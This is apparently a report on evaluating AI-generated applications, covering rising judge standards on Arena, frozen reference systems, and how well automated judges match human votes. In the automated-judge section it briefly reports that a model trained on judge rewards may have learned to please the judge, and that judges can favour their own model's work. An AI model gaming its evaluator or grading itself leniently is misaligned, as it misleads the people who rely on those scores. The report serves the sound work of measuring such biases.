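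*Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026) tested 817 people, varying both whether a picture was AI-generated and whether people were told it was. People rated the AI pictures as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same subjects, but telling people that a picture was AI-generated lowered its rating. Similarly, Sun and El Ali (2025) found that people trusted health information from a language model more than from a human source, but trusted text labeled as human more than text labeled as AI. Either study could have missed one of these opposing effects if it had not varied the label separately from the source.

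A study of applications should include some that work badly. A famous name might raise the rating of a good tracker by assimilation and lower the rating of a broken one by contrast, and the two effects could cancel out in an overall average. A group that sees no label is also useful, because without it the evaluator can't tell whether the famous name raised the ratings or the unknown one lowered them.

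The method has practical drawbacks. Some labels will be false, so the evaluator has to tell people the truth afterwards. Judges also have to notice and believe the label, and many participants in Kloft and colleagues' sham-AI experiment did not fully do so. If each person judges one application, the experiment needs about 160 people per label to have 80% power to detect a penalty the size of the one Gai and colleagues found (0.31 standard deviations).

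### Asking about expectations first

An evaluator can ask judges "How easy do you expect this to be?" and "What do you want it to do?" The answers can show whether one tool's judges started out more hopeful than another's, and whether a low rating came from someone who wanted a different application. The evaluator has to ask before showing the tracker, because people form opinions very quickly.

*Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability* reports an experiment in which 57 people saw screenshots of websites for between a twentieth of a second and ten seconds. They rated how usable they expected the sites to be, then rated them again after using them. The first ratings predicted the second poorly, so an expectation can't replace a trial.

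Subtracting a judge's expectation from their rating can create disagreement where there was none. If two judges both rate the tracker 4, but one expected a 5 and the other a 3, subtracting gives −1 and +1. It is safer to report both the expectation and the rating, and to compare judges who had similar expectations. Even then, the expectation may not have caused the rating, because someone who likes technology in general may both expect more and give higher scores.

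A judge who has just written down five wishes may also fixate on them and overlook better ideas, such as the unexpected features that pleased some of the requesters in the study by He and colleagues.

### Written requirements and more judges

Fixed written requirements make the vague prompt more specific. The evaluator could add that the tracker should have no contest and should leave missed days blank, then give the same text to the agent and every judge. The first requester might still prefer a contest but could agree that the task excluded one. If only the judges see the additions, the evaluation tests whether the agent can guess them. That can be worth testing, but the evaluator should say so in the report.

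The requirements need to be final before anyone sees the applications, because an evaluator who writes them afterwards may include whatever a favourite tool happened to do. Even then, two people can read "encouraging tone" and disagree about whether a cartoon trophy is encouraging or childish. More detailed requirements also make the test less like ordinary use, in which someone types a single sentence.

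Having several judges for each application reduces the influence of any one person's hopes, but it can't remove an expectation they share. If a company's name adds 0.4 points to the average judge's score, it will still add about 0.4 points with a thousand judges, and the smaller margin of error will make the inflated score look more trustworthy.

Using several judges can also reveal a split like the one between the two requesters. If 12 people give the contest version of the tracker a 5 and eight give it a 2, the evaluator should report what each group had hoped for, so that readers can tell which group they would belong to.

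## Do judges become stricter as AI improves?

Suppose one of the flatmates tries the habit tracker in January and calls it good enough. In December, after a year of using better applications, the same flatmate tries the unchanged tracker again and rejects it. Someone who saw only the two verdicts would probably think the tracker had got worse.

The best evidence on this question comes from chat answers rather than applications. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu investigated why users so often complain that an AI model has "got dumber". They analysed 1,260,967 blind votes that visitors to Arena's chat site cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Because a company can change the model behind a product's name, they kept only votes on pairs in which neither model could change. Some of these models were dated versions that the vendor publishes as fixed, such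 as gpt-4-0314, and others had a single set of publicly released weights. This left 106 models in 2,231 pairs.

### A simple model of a vote

Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe a vote on Arena's four-option ballot with three quantities: how good each answer seems to the voter, q(A) and q(B), and the voter's acceptance threshold, r. Leaving ties aside:

if max(q(A), q(B)) < r, the vote is "both are bad"; otherwise, the better answer wins

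The table applies this rule to invented scores out of 10 for seven prompts.

| Prompt | Model A's answer | Model B's answer | Vote if r = 4 | Vote if r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | A | A |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | A | A |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | B | B |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | A | Both bad |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | A | Both bad |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | B | Both bad |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | Both bad | Both bad |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 increases the number of "both are bad" votes from one to four, even though the answers are the same. A wins four of the six decisive votes at the lower threshold and two of the three at the higher one, so its share stays at two thirds.

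The formula doesn't guarantee this. If A had also won prompt 6, its share would have fallen from five in six to two in three. The reason to expect a steady ranking is psychological. Someone choosing between two answers on the same screen doesn't need to remember a standard, so a change in that standard should have little effect on the choice.

### The same models, rejected more often

Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared the votes on each pair of models only with other votes on the same pair. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and their combined share went from 15.5% to 23.3%. One of these pairs was gpt-4-0613 and claude-2.0, which were among the strongest models available in 2023, so the rise wasn't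 limited to models that had always been weak.

The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other, while ties hardly changed. In 2024, rejections rose by about 14 points, but the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat to within about two points. In 2023, its share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes, and only partly recovered.

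Few pairs lasted long enough to show the whole trend. Voters cast 92% of their votes in 2024, and about half of all votes were on pairs that people judged over two months or less. The long-term rise is therefore estimated by joining many short, overlapping periods. The rise is convincing because it also appears in the fourteen longer-lasting pairs, but the exact monthly rate is less certain.

### Did something other than the judges change?

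The models were fixed, but the prompts, the website and the voters could change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked whether such changes explained the results by repeating the analysis on different groups of votes.

| Votes or comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All pairs of unchanged models | 1.71 |
| Easy English prompts, one question only | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
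| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Pairs judged over at least six months | 1.10 |
| Only the trend between edits to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter identifier, seen over at least a month | 1.90 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Harder prompts are the most obvious alternative explanation. Arena's public log records each prompt's language and several signs of difficulty, and adjusting for these only lowered the rise to 1.63 points a month. But the log doesn't include the prompts' text, and the prompt features it records explain only about 2% of the variation in votes within pairs. The researchers calculate that unrecorded features could account for the whole trend if they were as closely linked to it as the recorded ones, and if recorded and unrecorded features together explained about 23% of the variation. That seems a lot for prompts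 alone, but the study can't rule it out.

A company could also have run a fixed model with different settings, such as a shorter limit on answers. That would often change how much the model wrote, so the researchers looked separately at the eight models whose answers had stayed about the same length. The rise was smaller for those models but still clear.

Arena edited its voting page 56 times during the period. At the eleven largest edits, the share of rejections jumped up or down by an average of 1.6 points, but it jumped just as much at 36 comparison dates. The edits therefore don't seem to explain the rise.

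Rejections rose by 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 identifiers with votes spanning at least a month, so a shift from enthusiastic early voters to sceptical later ones does not seem to fully explain the increase. People whose first recorded vote came in August 2024 were also about 12 points more likely to reject both answers than those who started in May 2023, even for the same pair of models. However, the identifiers come from network addresses, so some apparent newcomers may have been earlier voters on a new connection, and one address can cover a whole office.

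Seeing a strong pair of answers in one vote did not make people harsher in the next. The researchers could check this because Arena chose which models each person saw. When they compared verdicts from the same voter, people were slightly milder after seeing a strong model.

### Why would standards rise?

Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain the pattern with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book. In this theory, people judge something against a reference formed by combining their past experiences with similar things. As AI models improve, the reference rises, and a model that hasn't changed seems worse. In expectation-confirmation theory, by contrast, the standard comes mainly from what people expect of the product itself.

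If judges build up their reference over a long time, that would also explain why one strong answer made no difference. For example, if the reference were a simple average, reading a 9 after 100 answers that averaged 5 out of 10 would raise it only to 5.04.

Judging a system alongside better competitors for a whole session may have more effect. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) estimates that a speech system's average score can drop by up to about a point when listeners rate it among a narrower range of good systems. This estimate comes from the system whose score dropped most in each test, so chance probably exaggerates it.

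We can't tell from the votes whether people raised their thresholds or looked more closely. A voter who has learned to check dates and sources may notice an error they would have missed a year earlier, so the same answer gets a lower q although r is unchanged. To separate the two, an evaluator could plant errors in saved answers and ask judges to list what is wrong and say whether each answer is acceptable. Judges who find the same errors as before but accept fewer answers have raised their thresholds.

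The cause of the stricter verdicts is also uncertain. The average strength of the models on Arena rose almost linearly over time (a correlation of 0.99), so the data can't separate the effect of better AI from that of anything else that grew over those months, such as people's reliance on AI at work. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest an experiment in which some people use a stronger AI model and others a weaker one, and everyone then rates the same saved answers. A follow-up would show whether any difference lasted.

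People may become less dissatisfied even as their standards rise. During the study, rising standards roughly cancelled out the models' improvement. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) reports a later decline. In votes between the top 25 models, rejections fell from between 17 and 20% to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before answering, and later to about 9%. The models in the top 25 changed over time, so standards may have kept rising while the models improved faster. Gostev thinks that people's expectations and prompts changed too.

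### Correcting with frozen references

A frozen reference is an unchanged system or output that people judge again in every period. If judges have become stricter about everything, an evaluator can measure how much the reference's scores changed and subtract that from the change in other scores.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this on 18 models with many votes. For each model, they used only pairs that didn't include it to estimate how much stricter voters had become by each month. They subtracted that amount from the rejections on the model's own pairs. This correction cut the average rise in rejections by about 86%, from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse. Afterwards, only three did, and one seemed to be getting better.

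The same method could help someone evaluate an app-building tool over time. They could have the tool build a new habit tracker in January and again in June, and each time ask people to judge it alongside an old, unchanged tracker.

| | Judges who found it unacceptable in January | In June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tracker (frozen reference) | 20% | 29% | +9 points |
| The tool's newest tracker | 15% | 18% | +3 points |

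In June, 18% of judges rejected the tool's trackers, up from 15% in January. If the judges' stricter standards account for 9 points of the June figure, the corrected figure is 18 − 9 = 9%, a fall of six points by January's standard. Without the reference, the tool would seem to have got slightly worse.

Correcting the figures makes them less precise because all four percentages contain chance error. If each percentage is based on 400 independent votes, the margin of error on the corrected change is about eight points, which is too wide to show that a six-point improvement is real. With 1,600 votes each, the margin falls to about four points.

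Subtracting 9 points also assumes that stricter judges reject every application 9 points more often. In the voting model, a higher threshold affects only outputs between the old standard and the new one, so an excellent tracker would still pass and one that won't open would still fail. On Arena, the monthly rise was similar for weak, middling and strong pairs, at 1.63, 1.76 and 1.75 points. The rise may not be as uniform for applications, so it would be safer to use several references of different quality.

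Judges can also become more lenient. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 scientists rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds included the same human-written idea, and its average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, although this could have been chance. The researchers had used the first ratings to choose better AI ideas for the second round, and the new ideas seemed better until the researchers adjusted for the rise in the repeated idea's score. Individual ratings were so inconsistent that a single scientist's score would have had to change by about 4.4 points to be convincing. A repeated idea is therefore a much more useful reference if many people rate it.

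Researchers who study computer-generated speech have tested old and new systems together for years. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns that average scores from separate listening tests aren't comparable and advises including older systems in new tests. Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, did this with leading systems from a 2013 competition. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, had listeners rate voices from many earlier competitions and found strong correlations with the original results. This means the order of the systems stayed similar, but it doesn't show that listeners were as generous as before.

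Holding an old model's ranking score constant is not enough to correct for stricter judges. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that the company set mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1 to 1,114 points every time it calculated the scores. This makes relative scores easier to compare over time, but the model would still have 1,114 points even if people rejected both answers twice as often as before.

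### Keeping old applications running

A saved application could be an even better reference than a fixed chat model, because judges could use the same habit tracker, built from the same prompt, every time, while the chat model has to answer new prompts. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, visitors to Arena almost never reuse a prompt for different pairs of models, so the evaluator would have to add fixed examples.

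To keep the tracker unchanged, the evaluator needs to save the code, the exact version of every library and the starting contents of the database, and replace any outside service with a local copy. Otherwise, a library update could break the tracker's calendar, or the outside service that sends its reminders could shut down. Arena ran each application on its WebDev site in a separate virtual machine, which would also work for a saved tracker. The evaluator should restore the original data before each judge begins, and set the clock to the same date if the streaks depend on the date.

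A browser agent could then check at the start of each period that the tracker still works as it did at first. If a browser update stops ticks from saving, a rise in rejections would reflect that fault rather than stricter judges.

Judges shouldn't know which applications are references, and they need the same tasks, time and questions in every period. It would help to invite some judges back and recruit some new ones. Returning judges can show whether the same people have become stricter, but they may find the tracker easier to use because they remember it. New judges don't have that advantage, but they may differ from earlier new judges in other ways.

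Scores need a reference even when the judges stay the same. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied scores for 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent between March and August 2026. A stricter reviewer joined in May, and the raw scores then showed almost no improvement. One reviewer had scored every batch, so the researchers could measure the difference between the two and correct for it. The agent's adjusted score rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. However, Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that the correction would have missed any gradual change in strictness that both reviewers shared. Having both score some of the March recordings again in August would help reveal such a change.

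No published study seems to have asked people to judge the same generated applications again months later. *WebCraftBench* (2026) comes closest. It took 200 sessions from its own copy of Code Arena, 197 of which still had a valid pair of applications, and had six more people review and correct the original votes. This improved the votes, but it wasn't meant to test whether standards had changed over time.

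Many evaluations couldn't detect a change in standards even if they showed judges old applications again, because their ballots don't record whether an application is acceptable. In *WebViSE* (2026), people comparing two websites could answer "No Preference" whether they liked both equally or found both poor. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted some chat votes in which people can only pick a winner or skip, and it leaves out the skips. Mixing these votes with the older kind would make "both are bad" seem rarer even if people's opinions hadn't changed. Asking separately whether each application is acceptable avoids this problem, as long as the question's wording stays the same.

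Stricter standards may affect applications differently from chat answers. Many of the "both bad" votes on WebDev Arena went to code that wouldn't run, which people would have rejected under almost any standard. As code agents produce fewer broken applications, more verdicts will depend on whether a working application is good enough, so a change in judges' standards could have a larger effect.

### When people really do need more

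One reasonable objection to correcting for stricter judges is that they may be right. Suppose the flatmates were happy in January with a tracker that saved their ticks. By December, three more people have moved in, and everyone wants to use the tracker offline on the train. The tracker works exactly as it did before, but it no longer meets their needs. A corrected score would show that it hadn't got worse, but that would be a poor reason to keep using it.

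Chen, Zheng and Zhu accept this point and recommend reporting both a fixed-standard measure and a current one. In the app-building example, the evaluator would report that 18% of judges found the June tracker unacceptable and that about 9% would have found it unacceptable by January's standard. The developer needs the 9% figure to tell whether the tool has improved, while the 18% figure matters more to someone deciding whether to use it in June.

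## Can automated judges stand in for people?

Twenty people can compare two versions of the habit tracker in an afternoon, but someone has to recruit them again for the next version. An automated judge is available immediately and costs much less. It is only worth using if its verdicts are close to those people would give, which depends partly on what evidence it has.

### Code, screenshots and recordings

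The simplest automated judge reads the prompt and the source code, so it has to predict what will happen when a user presses a button. Other judges look at screenshots, which can show pale text or overlapping panels but not whether a ticked box stays ticked after the page reloads.

A judge can also study a recording of a browser agent using the application. The recording contains a screenshot for each step, the agent's actions and sometimes its reasoning. Chi and colleagues call this Interaction-as-a-Judge, and they made recordings in three ways. The most expensive agent looked at the screen after every action before choosing the next. A cheaper one planned all its actions from the first screen and the code, so it couldn't react if a pop-up covered the next button. The cheapest method used no AI model and randomly clicked or typed in the visible controls.

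An agent that uses an application this way does not experience it as a person would. For games, the researchers paused the game while the agent decided what to do, then usually ran it for half a second, so the agent could tell whether a character jumps but not whether the game is too fast to be fun.

### Do recordings help to predict votes?

Chi and colleagues tested automated judges on 6,858 votes that visitors to Code Arena cast in July 2026. They kept a vote only if the visitor had picked a winner after spending one to ten minutes with the applications. Both applications had to use React and compile, and their code had to differ by more than 5% of its characters. They also left out votes from the European Union, the United Kingdom and a few other European countries.

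These filters exclude ties, so a judge that guessed at random would agree with half the votes. They exclude failed builds, which removes some of the easiest decisions. The judge also never has to recognise that neither application is good enough.

Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. It agreed with 65.6% of votes when given only the code, 67.6% when also given a screenshot of the first page, and 69.1% when given a recording of up to 30 actions as well. The total gain is equivalent to about 240 more correct predictions, and over half of it came from the screenshot.

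For another judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, neither screenshots nor recordings made a detectable difference. The researchers suspect that this model is better suited to reading code and uses images poorly. Evaluators therefore need to test whether extra evidence helps the judge they plan to use.

Chi and colleagues also trained their own judge, using 20,160 earlier votes to teach a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, to score the preferred application higher. Developers call this a reward model because they can use its scores as rewards when training other models. The paper gives the judge's accuracy with recordings as 70.2% in the introduction and 70.8% in the results, and the tables don't show which is right. One table lists 70.18%, but for a separate experiment on games.

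The two figures may describe different versions of the judge. The accuracy with code alone also appears twice, as 68.2% and 69.7%. The 69.7% belongs to a version that read the full code, and the researchers tested another that read only the main file. If the lower figures come from the main-file version, recordings added 2.0 points with the main file and 1.1 points with the full code. The gain with the full code may be smaller partly because adding a recording brought about 60% of applications to the model's input limit, so some of the code may have been cut.

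The experiments on games suggest that recordings help because they show how the screen changes. A reward model given no code agreed with 64.4% of votes when it had only the first frame, 67.8% with four frames and 69.3% with all 26. Sharper screenshots made almost no difference. Adding the agent's actions and reasoning as text didn't help either, in a version that was given the code.

### Can a judge tell whether a feature works?

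Chi and colleagues tested whether judges can find faults, which is a different task from predicting preferences. They used 67 projects in which people had asked an agent to make a game and then improve it. GPT 5.6 Luna turned users' complaints into requirements. For example, a complaint that the character fell through platforms became a requirement that the character can stand on them. A person then confirmed that the feature was broken in the version the user had complained about. In later versions, a requirement counted as working if the user confirmed the fix or stopped mentioning the fault, and a person checked this too.

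This produced 323 broken requirements and 89 working ones. The table shows the results for GPT 5.6 Sol, which performed best of the three models.

| | Code only | With interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Broken requirements marked as broken | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Working requirements marked as working | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Average of the two rates | 77.0% | 81.6% |
| Share of all 412 requirements marked correctly | about 69% | about 76% |

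The paper's main result is a rise from 77.0% to 81.6%. This score gives equal weight to broken and working requirements, although the dataset has over three times as many broken ones. Interaction helped mainly with the broken ones. All three models did better with interaction, including Luna, whose vote predictions had not improved with it.

False alarms become a bigger problem when most of an application's requirements work. Suppose 90 of the habit tracker's 100 requirements work. At the rates in the table, the judge would catch about seven of the ten faults. It would also fail to confirm about seven of the 90 working features. If it marked all of those as broken, only half of its 14 fault reports would be real.

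The judges also had a list of requirements to check. Without one, they still had trouble finding what was broken. The browser agents that agreed with reviewers on about 86% of Vibe Code Bench's steps had a list too, so their results don't show that an agent can work out what to test without one.

An agent can use the same kind of checking to repair its own work. Chi and colleagues gave GPT 5.6 Luna five attempts to fix each broken game. It repaired 75.5% of the broken requirements when it could play the game between attempts, and 55.4% when it could only reread the code. GPT 5.6 Sol, rather than a person, decided which repairs had worked. Playing the game led to more successful repairs even when Sol checked them only by reading the code.

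### Votes that reviewers had corrected

*WebCraftBench*, from a team at the technology company Tencent, reports 85.3% agreement with people. Before its browser agent starts testing an application, a tool adds a counter to every statement in the JavaScript code. If three actions in a row run no new code, another AI model reads the code that hasn't run and suggests what to try next. In the habit tracker, it might suggest opening a settings page that the agent had overlooked.

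After up to 100 steps, an automated judge scores the application's looks, its usability and how well it meets a checklist based on the prompt. For looks and usability, the judge lists strengths in the first round and faults in the second, then checks both lists against the evidence in the third and gives a score.

*WebCraftBench* compared the combined scores with people's choices in 197 pairs of applications, and the two matched in 168 pairs (85.3%). Chi and colleagues report a much lower figure, 69.1%, but the results can't be compared directly. Each Code Arena vote in their test was one visitor's choice, made for any reason or by a careless click. In *WebCraftBench*, reviewers had already corrected the votes, and two more people had rechecked a random fifth. If a visitor clicked on the wrong application, a judge that chose the better one would be marked wrong in Chi and colleagues' test,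 but in *WebCraftBench* a reviewer would probably have corrected the vote.

The studies also used different applications and different automated judges. The 85.3% comes from only 197 pairs, so it has a margin of error of about five points. *WebCraftBench* doesn't report how often its judge agreed with the original votes, a figure that would have allowed a better comparison.

The automated judge disagreed with people most often on pairs with similar scores. It agreed with them on 73.8% of the 65 pairs with the smallest score differences and 90.9% of the other 132. On the 50 pairs with the largest differences, agreement was 98%. An evaluator could therefore send the closest third of the pairs to people and rely on the automated judge for most of the rest.

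The only disagreement among those 50 pairs was about a Sudoku game. The person chose a polished version that crashed when play began, while the automated judge preferred a plainer one that worked. Agreeing with people doesn't always make a judge better, at least at picking the more effective application.

### Experts with a checklist

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaced visitors' votes with experts' verdicts. Two experts first rejudged 100 pairs from WebDev Arena. With ties included, the experts agreed with the original voters on 53.0% of pairs and with each other on 65.0%. Without ties, these figures rose to 77.9% and 90.0%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a difference was large enough to matter.

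To make the verdicts more consistent, the researchers used rubric trees, which divide a prompt into smaller and smaller requirements until each can be checked with a yes-or-no question. The tree for the habit tracker would have three main branches, covering its purpose (such as sharing habits with a flatmate), what is on the page (such as a calendar), and what happens when someone uses it. The trees averaged about 30 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the trees, because a person needed about 20 minutes to write each one.

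Two experts using the trees and a set of guidelines agreed on 89.7% of pairs, even counting ties. Part of the improvement must come from telling them what to value. The guidelines put working features ahead of looks unless the prompt emphasized design, so an expert who cared more about looks had to set that preference aside. The high agreement shows that people can apply the same standard, but not that the person who wrote the prompt would have chosen that standard.

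On the final 654 pairs, the best automated judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched the experts' verdicts 66.1% of the time, compared with 84.8% for people. The gap may partly reflect how the judges handled ties. About 21% of the experts' verdicts were ties, so a judge that never called a tie could have matched at most 78.9% of them. Both models date from 2025, and today's models may do better.

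A browser agent did worse than either of them, at 56.1%. It followed the rubric trees, but its mistakes in planning, clicking and interpreting the screen accumulated. Li and colleagues investigated this with 502 separate checks of whether a feature worked. DeepSeek-V3, reading only the code, passed 93.5% of the working features, but only 69.6% of the features it passed worked. The browser agent passed only 70.3% of the working features, but 82.4% of the features it passed worked. Judges that read code tended to credit features that only looked complete, while the agent rejected some working features because it couldn't operate them.

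Both kinds of automated judge could also be too literal. In one test, a page had to let users rate a "Demonstration". The generated page called it a "Presentation" instead. People accepted this as the same thing, but the automated judges didn't.

### How much agreement is possible?

If people disagree with each other, no automated judge can agree with all of them. Suppose a judge matches careful experts on a share *a* of pairs, and ordinary voters match the same experts on a share *v*. If their errors are unrelated and nobody calls a tie, the judge will agree with the voters this often:

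agreement = a × v + (1 − a) × (1 − v)

The second part counts pairs on which the judge and the voter make the same mistake. If *a* is 0.853 (from *WebCraftBench*) and *v* is 0.779 (the rate at which the experts in Li and colleagues' study matched voters), the formula gives 69.7%, close to the 69.1% on Code Arena. The two inputs come from different sites and kinds of review, so the match may be a coincidence. But the calculation shows that one judge could plausibly score 85% against reviewed votes and 70% against individual ones.

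With the same *v*, a judge that always matched the experts would agree with only 77.9% of voters. A judge could beat that by learning tastes that voters share but experts don't, such as a liking for animations.

An automated judge can also match people's votes more often than two people match each other. If 70% of people prefer one version of the habit tracker, two randomly chosen people will make the same choice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always picks the more popular version will match 70% of people. A judge that predicts votes better than the average person may still be unable to tell what a particular person wants. A majority choice is also more stable than a single vote. In *BrowserArena* (2025), which compares AI agents that browse the web, new users judged some of the tasks again, and their majority choice broadly agreed with the original votes.

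A judge given only the prompt could not have inferred that one requester wanted a contest with missed days in red and the other wanted quiet encouragement. Predicting such votes would require more information about the person.

### Position, code length and a model's own work

Random errors tend to cancel out over many applications, but a bias can keep favouring the same tool. The easiest bias to detect is a preference for whichever application comes first or second. Li and colleagues showed three judges each pair in both orders and told them to ignore the position. When asked for a direct choice, GPT-4.1 favoured the second position in 15.8% of pairs and the first in 0.9%, while DeepSeek-V3 favoured the first in 11.6% and the second in 4.3%.

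Judging every pair in both orders keeps the order from favoring one tool. If the verdict changes with the order, it doesn't show a consistent preference, and the pair is a good candidate for human review. The experts had called ties on these pairs no more often than they had picked winners, so the pairs weren't just close calls.

Judges that read code may also favour longer code, which matters most when developers use their scores to train other models. Chi and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen-3.5-9B, one with rewards from a judge that read only code and the other with rewards from a judge that saw only recordings. The copy trained with the recordings judge wrote 35.7% less code, and 88.5% of its websites built successfully, compared with 81.3% for the other copy. The researchers describe the overall quality of the two as comparable, so the extra code doesn't seem to have made the websites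 better.

Among websites that worked, the copy trained on recordings had a win rate 6.7 points higher than the original model's. Another automated judge, adjusted to match Arena's ranking, picked the winners. People have not yet compared the websites, so the training may partly have taught the model to make websites that automated judges pick.

An automated judge may also favour its own model's work, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found with medical answers. Although that study didn't cover generated applications, its finding is a good reason not to let the model that built the habit tracker decide whether it is finished. Another reason is that even the best models' work can fall short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. *We tried to automate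 Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives graphic design and planning research projects as examples of such tasks.

Favouritism doesn't always show up in rankings of AI models. *WebCraftBench* ranked 17 models, including its main judge, Claude Opus 4.8. When the researchers replaced that judge with Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose model family wasn't in the ranking, 130 of the 136 pairs of models stayed in the same order. Claude Opus 5 remained first, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from sixth to seventh.

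This suggests that any bias towards Claude models was small, but the test changed only the scoring. Gemini used the same recordings and checklists, and Claude Opus 4.8 had also explored the applications and helped to write those checklists. Tencent's own models are also in the ranking, and outsiders can't repeat the evaluation because the company has not released the data or code.

### Which qualities count most?

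An automated judge that scores several qualities needs a rule for combining the scores. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) bases its rule on a survey. The benchmark has 24 measures in nine groups, including code quality, looks, accessibility and how well the functions match the prompt. Staff at a partner company ranked the groups by importance, then ranked the measures within each group. The researchers kept 141 of the 899 responses and discarded the rest because those people had finished in two minutes or less.

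Each group earned more points the higher a person ranked it, and its weight was its share of all points. Matching the requested functions received the most weight, at 13.8%, while visual quality received 9.0%. Designers gave visual quality 20.8%, compared with 8.6% from developers, though only two designers took part.

A ranking doesn't show how much more one thing matters than another. The published weights imply that first place earned eight of the 36 points and last place earned none, so working functions would have received only 22.2% of the weight even if everyone had ranked them first. Someone who has no use for a habit tracker that loses ticks can't express that in a ranking, and a high score for looks and tidy code could partly make up for the fault.

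The weights also reflect what people said was important, which may differ from what they would choose after using two applications. Liu and colleagues could test this by fitting weights to people's votes and comparing them with the survey weights. Weighting also can't correct a poor measurement. The judge that scores the requested functions reads the code without running it, so a button that does nothing could still earn credit on the measure with the most weight.

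### Useful averages from unreliable verdicts

An automated judge can be wrong about many individual applications and still rank models well. In *UI2App*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models rebuild applications from screenshots and used GPT-6 Luna to assess the results from the code and new screenshots. They compared its assessments of 45 applications per model with those of people who had used the applications. When GPT-6 Luna and the people both considered a type of interaction relevant, they agreed 81.8% of the time on whether it worked. Yet the automated scores put all six models in the same order as the human scores, with a correlation of 0.991.

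The models differed a lot, which made them easier to rank. On the full set of applications, the best scored 36.8 out of 100, and the model with the most faithful visual copies scored only 8.1. *WebCraftBench* covers models that are closer together, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with Code Arena's. The two rankings broadly agreed on which models were strong or weak, but not on the exact order.

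Random errors by an automated judge make the difference between two models look smaller. Suppose people would prefer model A's application for 60% of prompts, but the judge picks the wrong one 30% of the time. Model A will win only 54% of the judge's comparisons (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). Detecting model A's lead then takes about 1,220 independent comparisons, instead of the 190 or so needed if the judge made no errors. Automated verdicts may be cheap enough to make this worthwhile, but each comparison needs a new pair of applications, because judging the same pair again would often repeat the same mistake.

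### What to delegate and what people should still check

On this evidence, an automated judge can check that applications start, work through a written list of steps, compare early versions during development, and separate strong models from weak ones over many prompts. Where possible, the judge should use the application as well as read the code, and compare applications directly instead of scoring each one. In the tests by Li and colleagues, direct comparison raised agreement with the experts by more than eight points on average.

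People should still decide whether an application is what the requester wanted and whether it is pleasant to use for more than a few minutes. They should also decide between tools with similar scores. None of these studies tested whether an automated judge can predict who will still be using a habit tracker after a month.

Before relying on an automated judge, the evaluator should have at least two people separately judge a random sample of the applications it judged. If the judge agrees with people 75% of the time and people agree with each other 78% of the time, the judge has little room to improve by this measure. If people instead agree with each other 95% of the time, the judge is missing something that people can easily see.

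During the study, people should review close scores, verdicts that change with the order of presentation, and reported faults that would change the result. They should also check a random sample of the features that the judge passed, because no one will otherwise report the faults it missed. If they check 100 of these features and find no faults, probably fewer than 3% of all the passed features have faults.

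The evaluator has to repeat these checks after changing the judge. When *WebCraftBench* switched its judge from Claude to Gemini, the average usability score rose from 60.1 to 75.7 out of 100, although the applications and recordings were the same. A team that changed judges between two versions of the habit tracker could easily mistake a similar rise for an improvement in the app.
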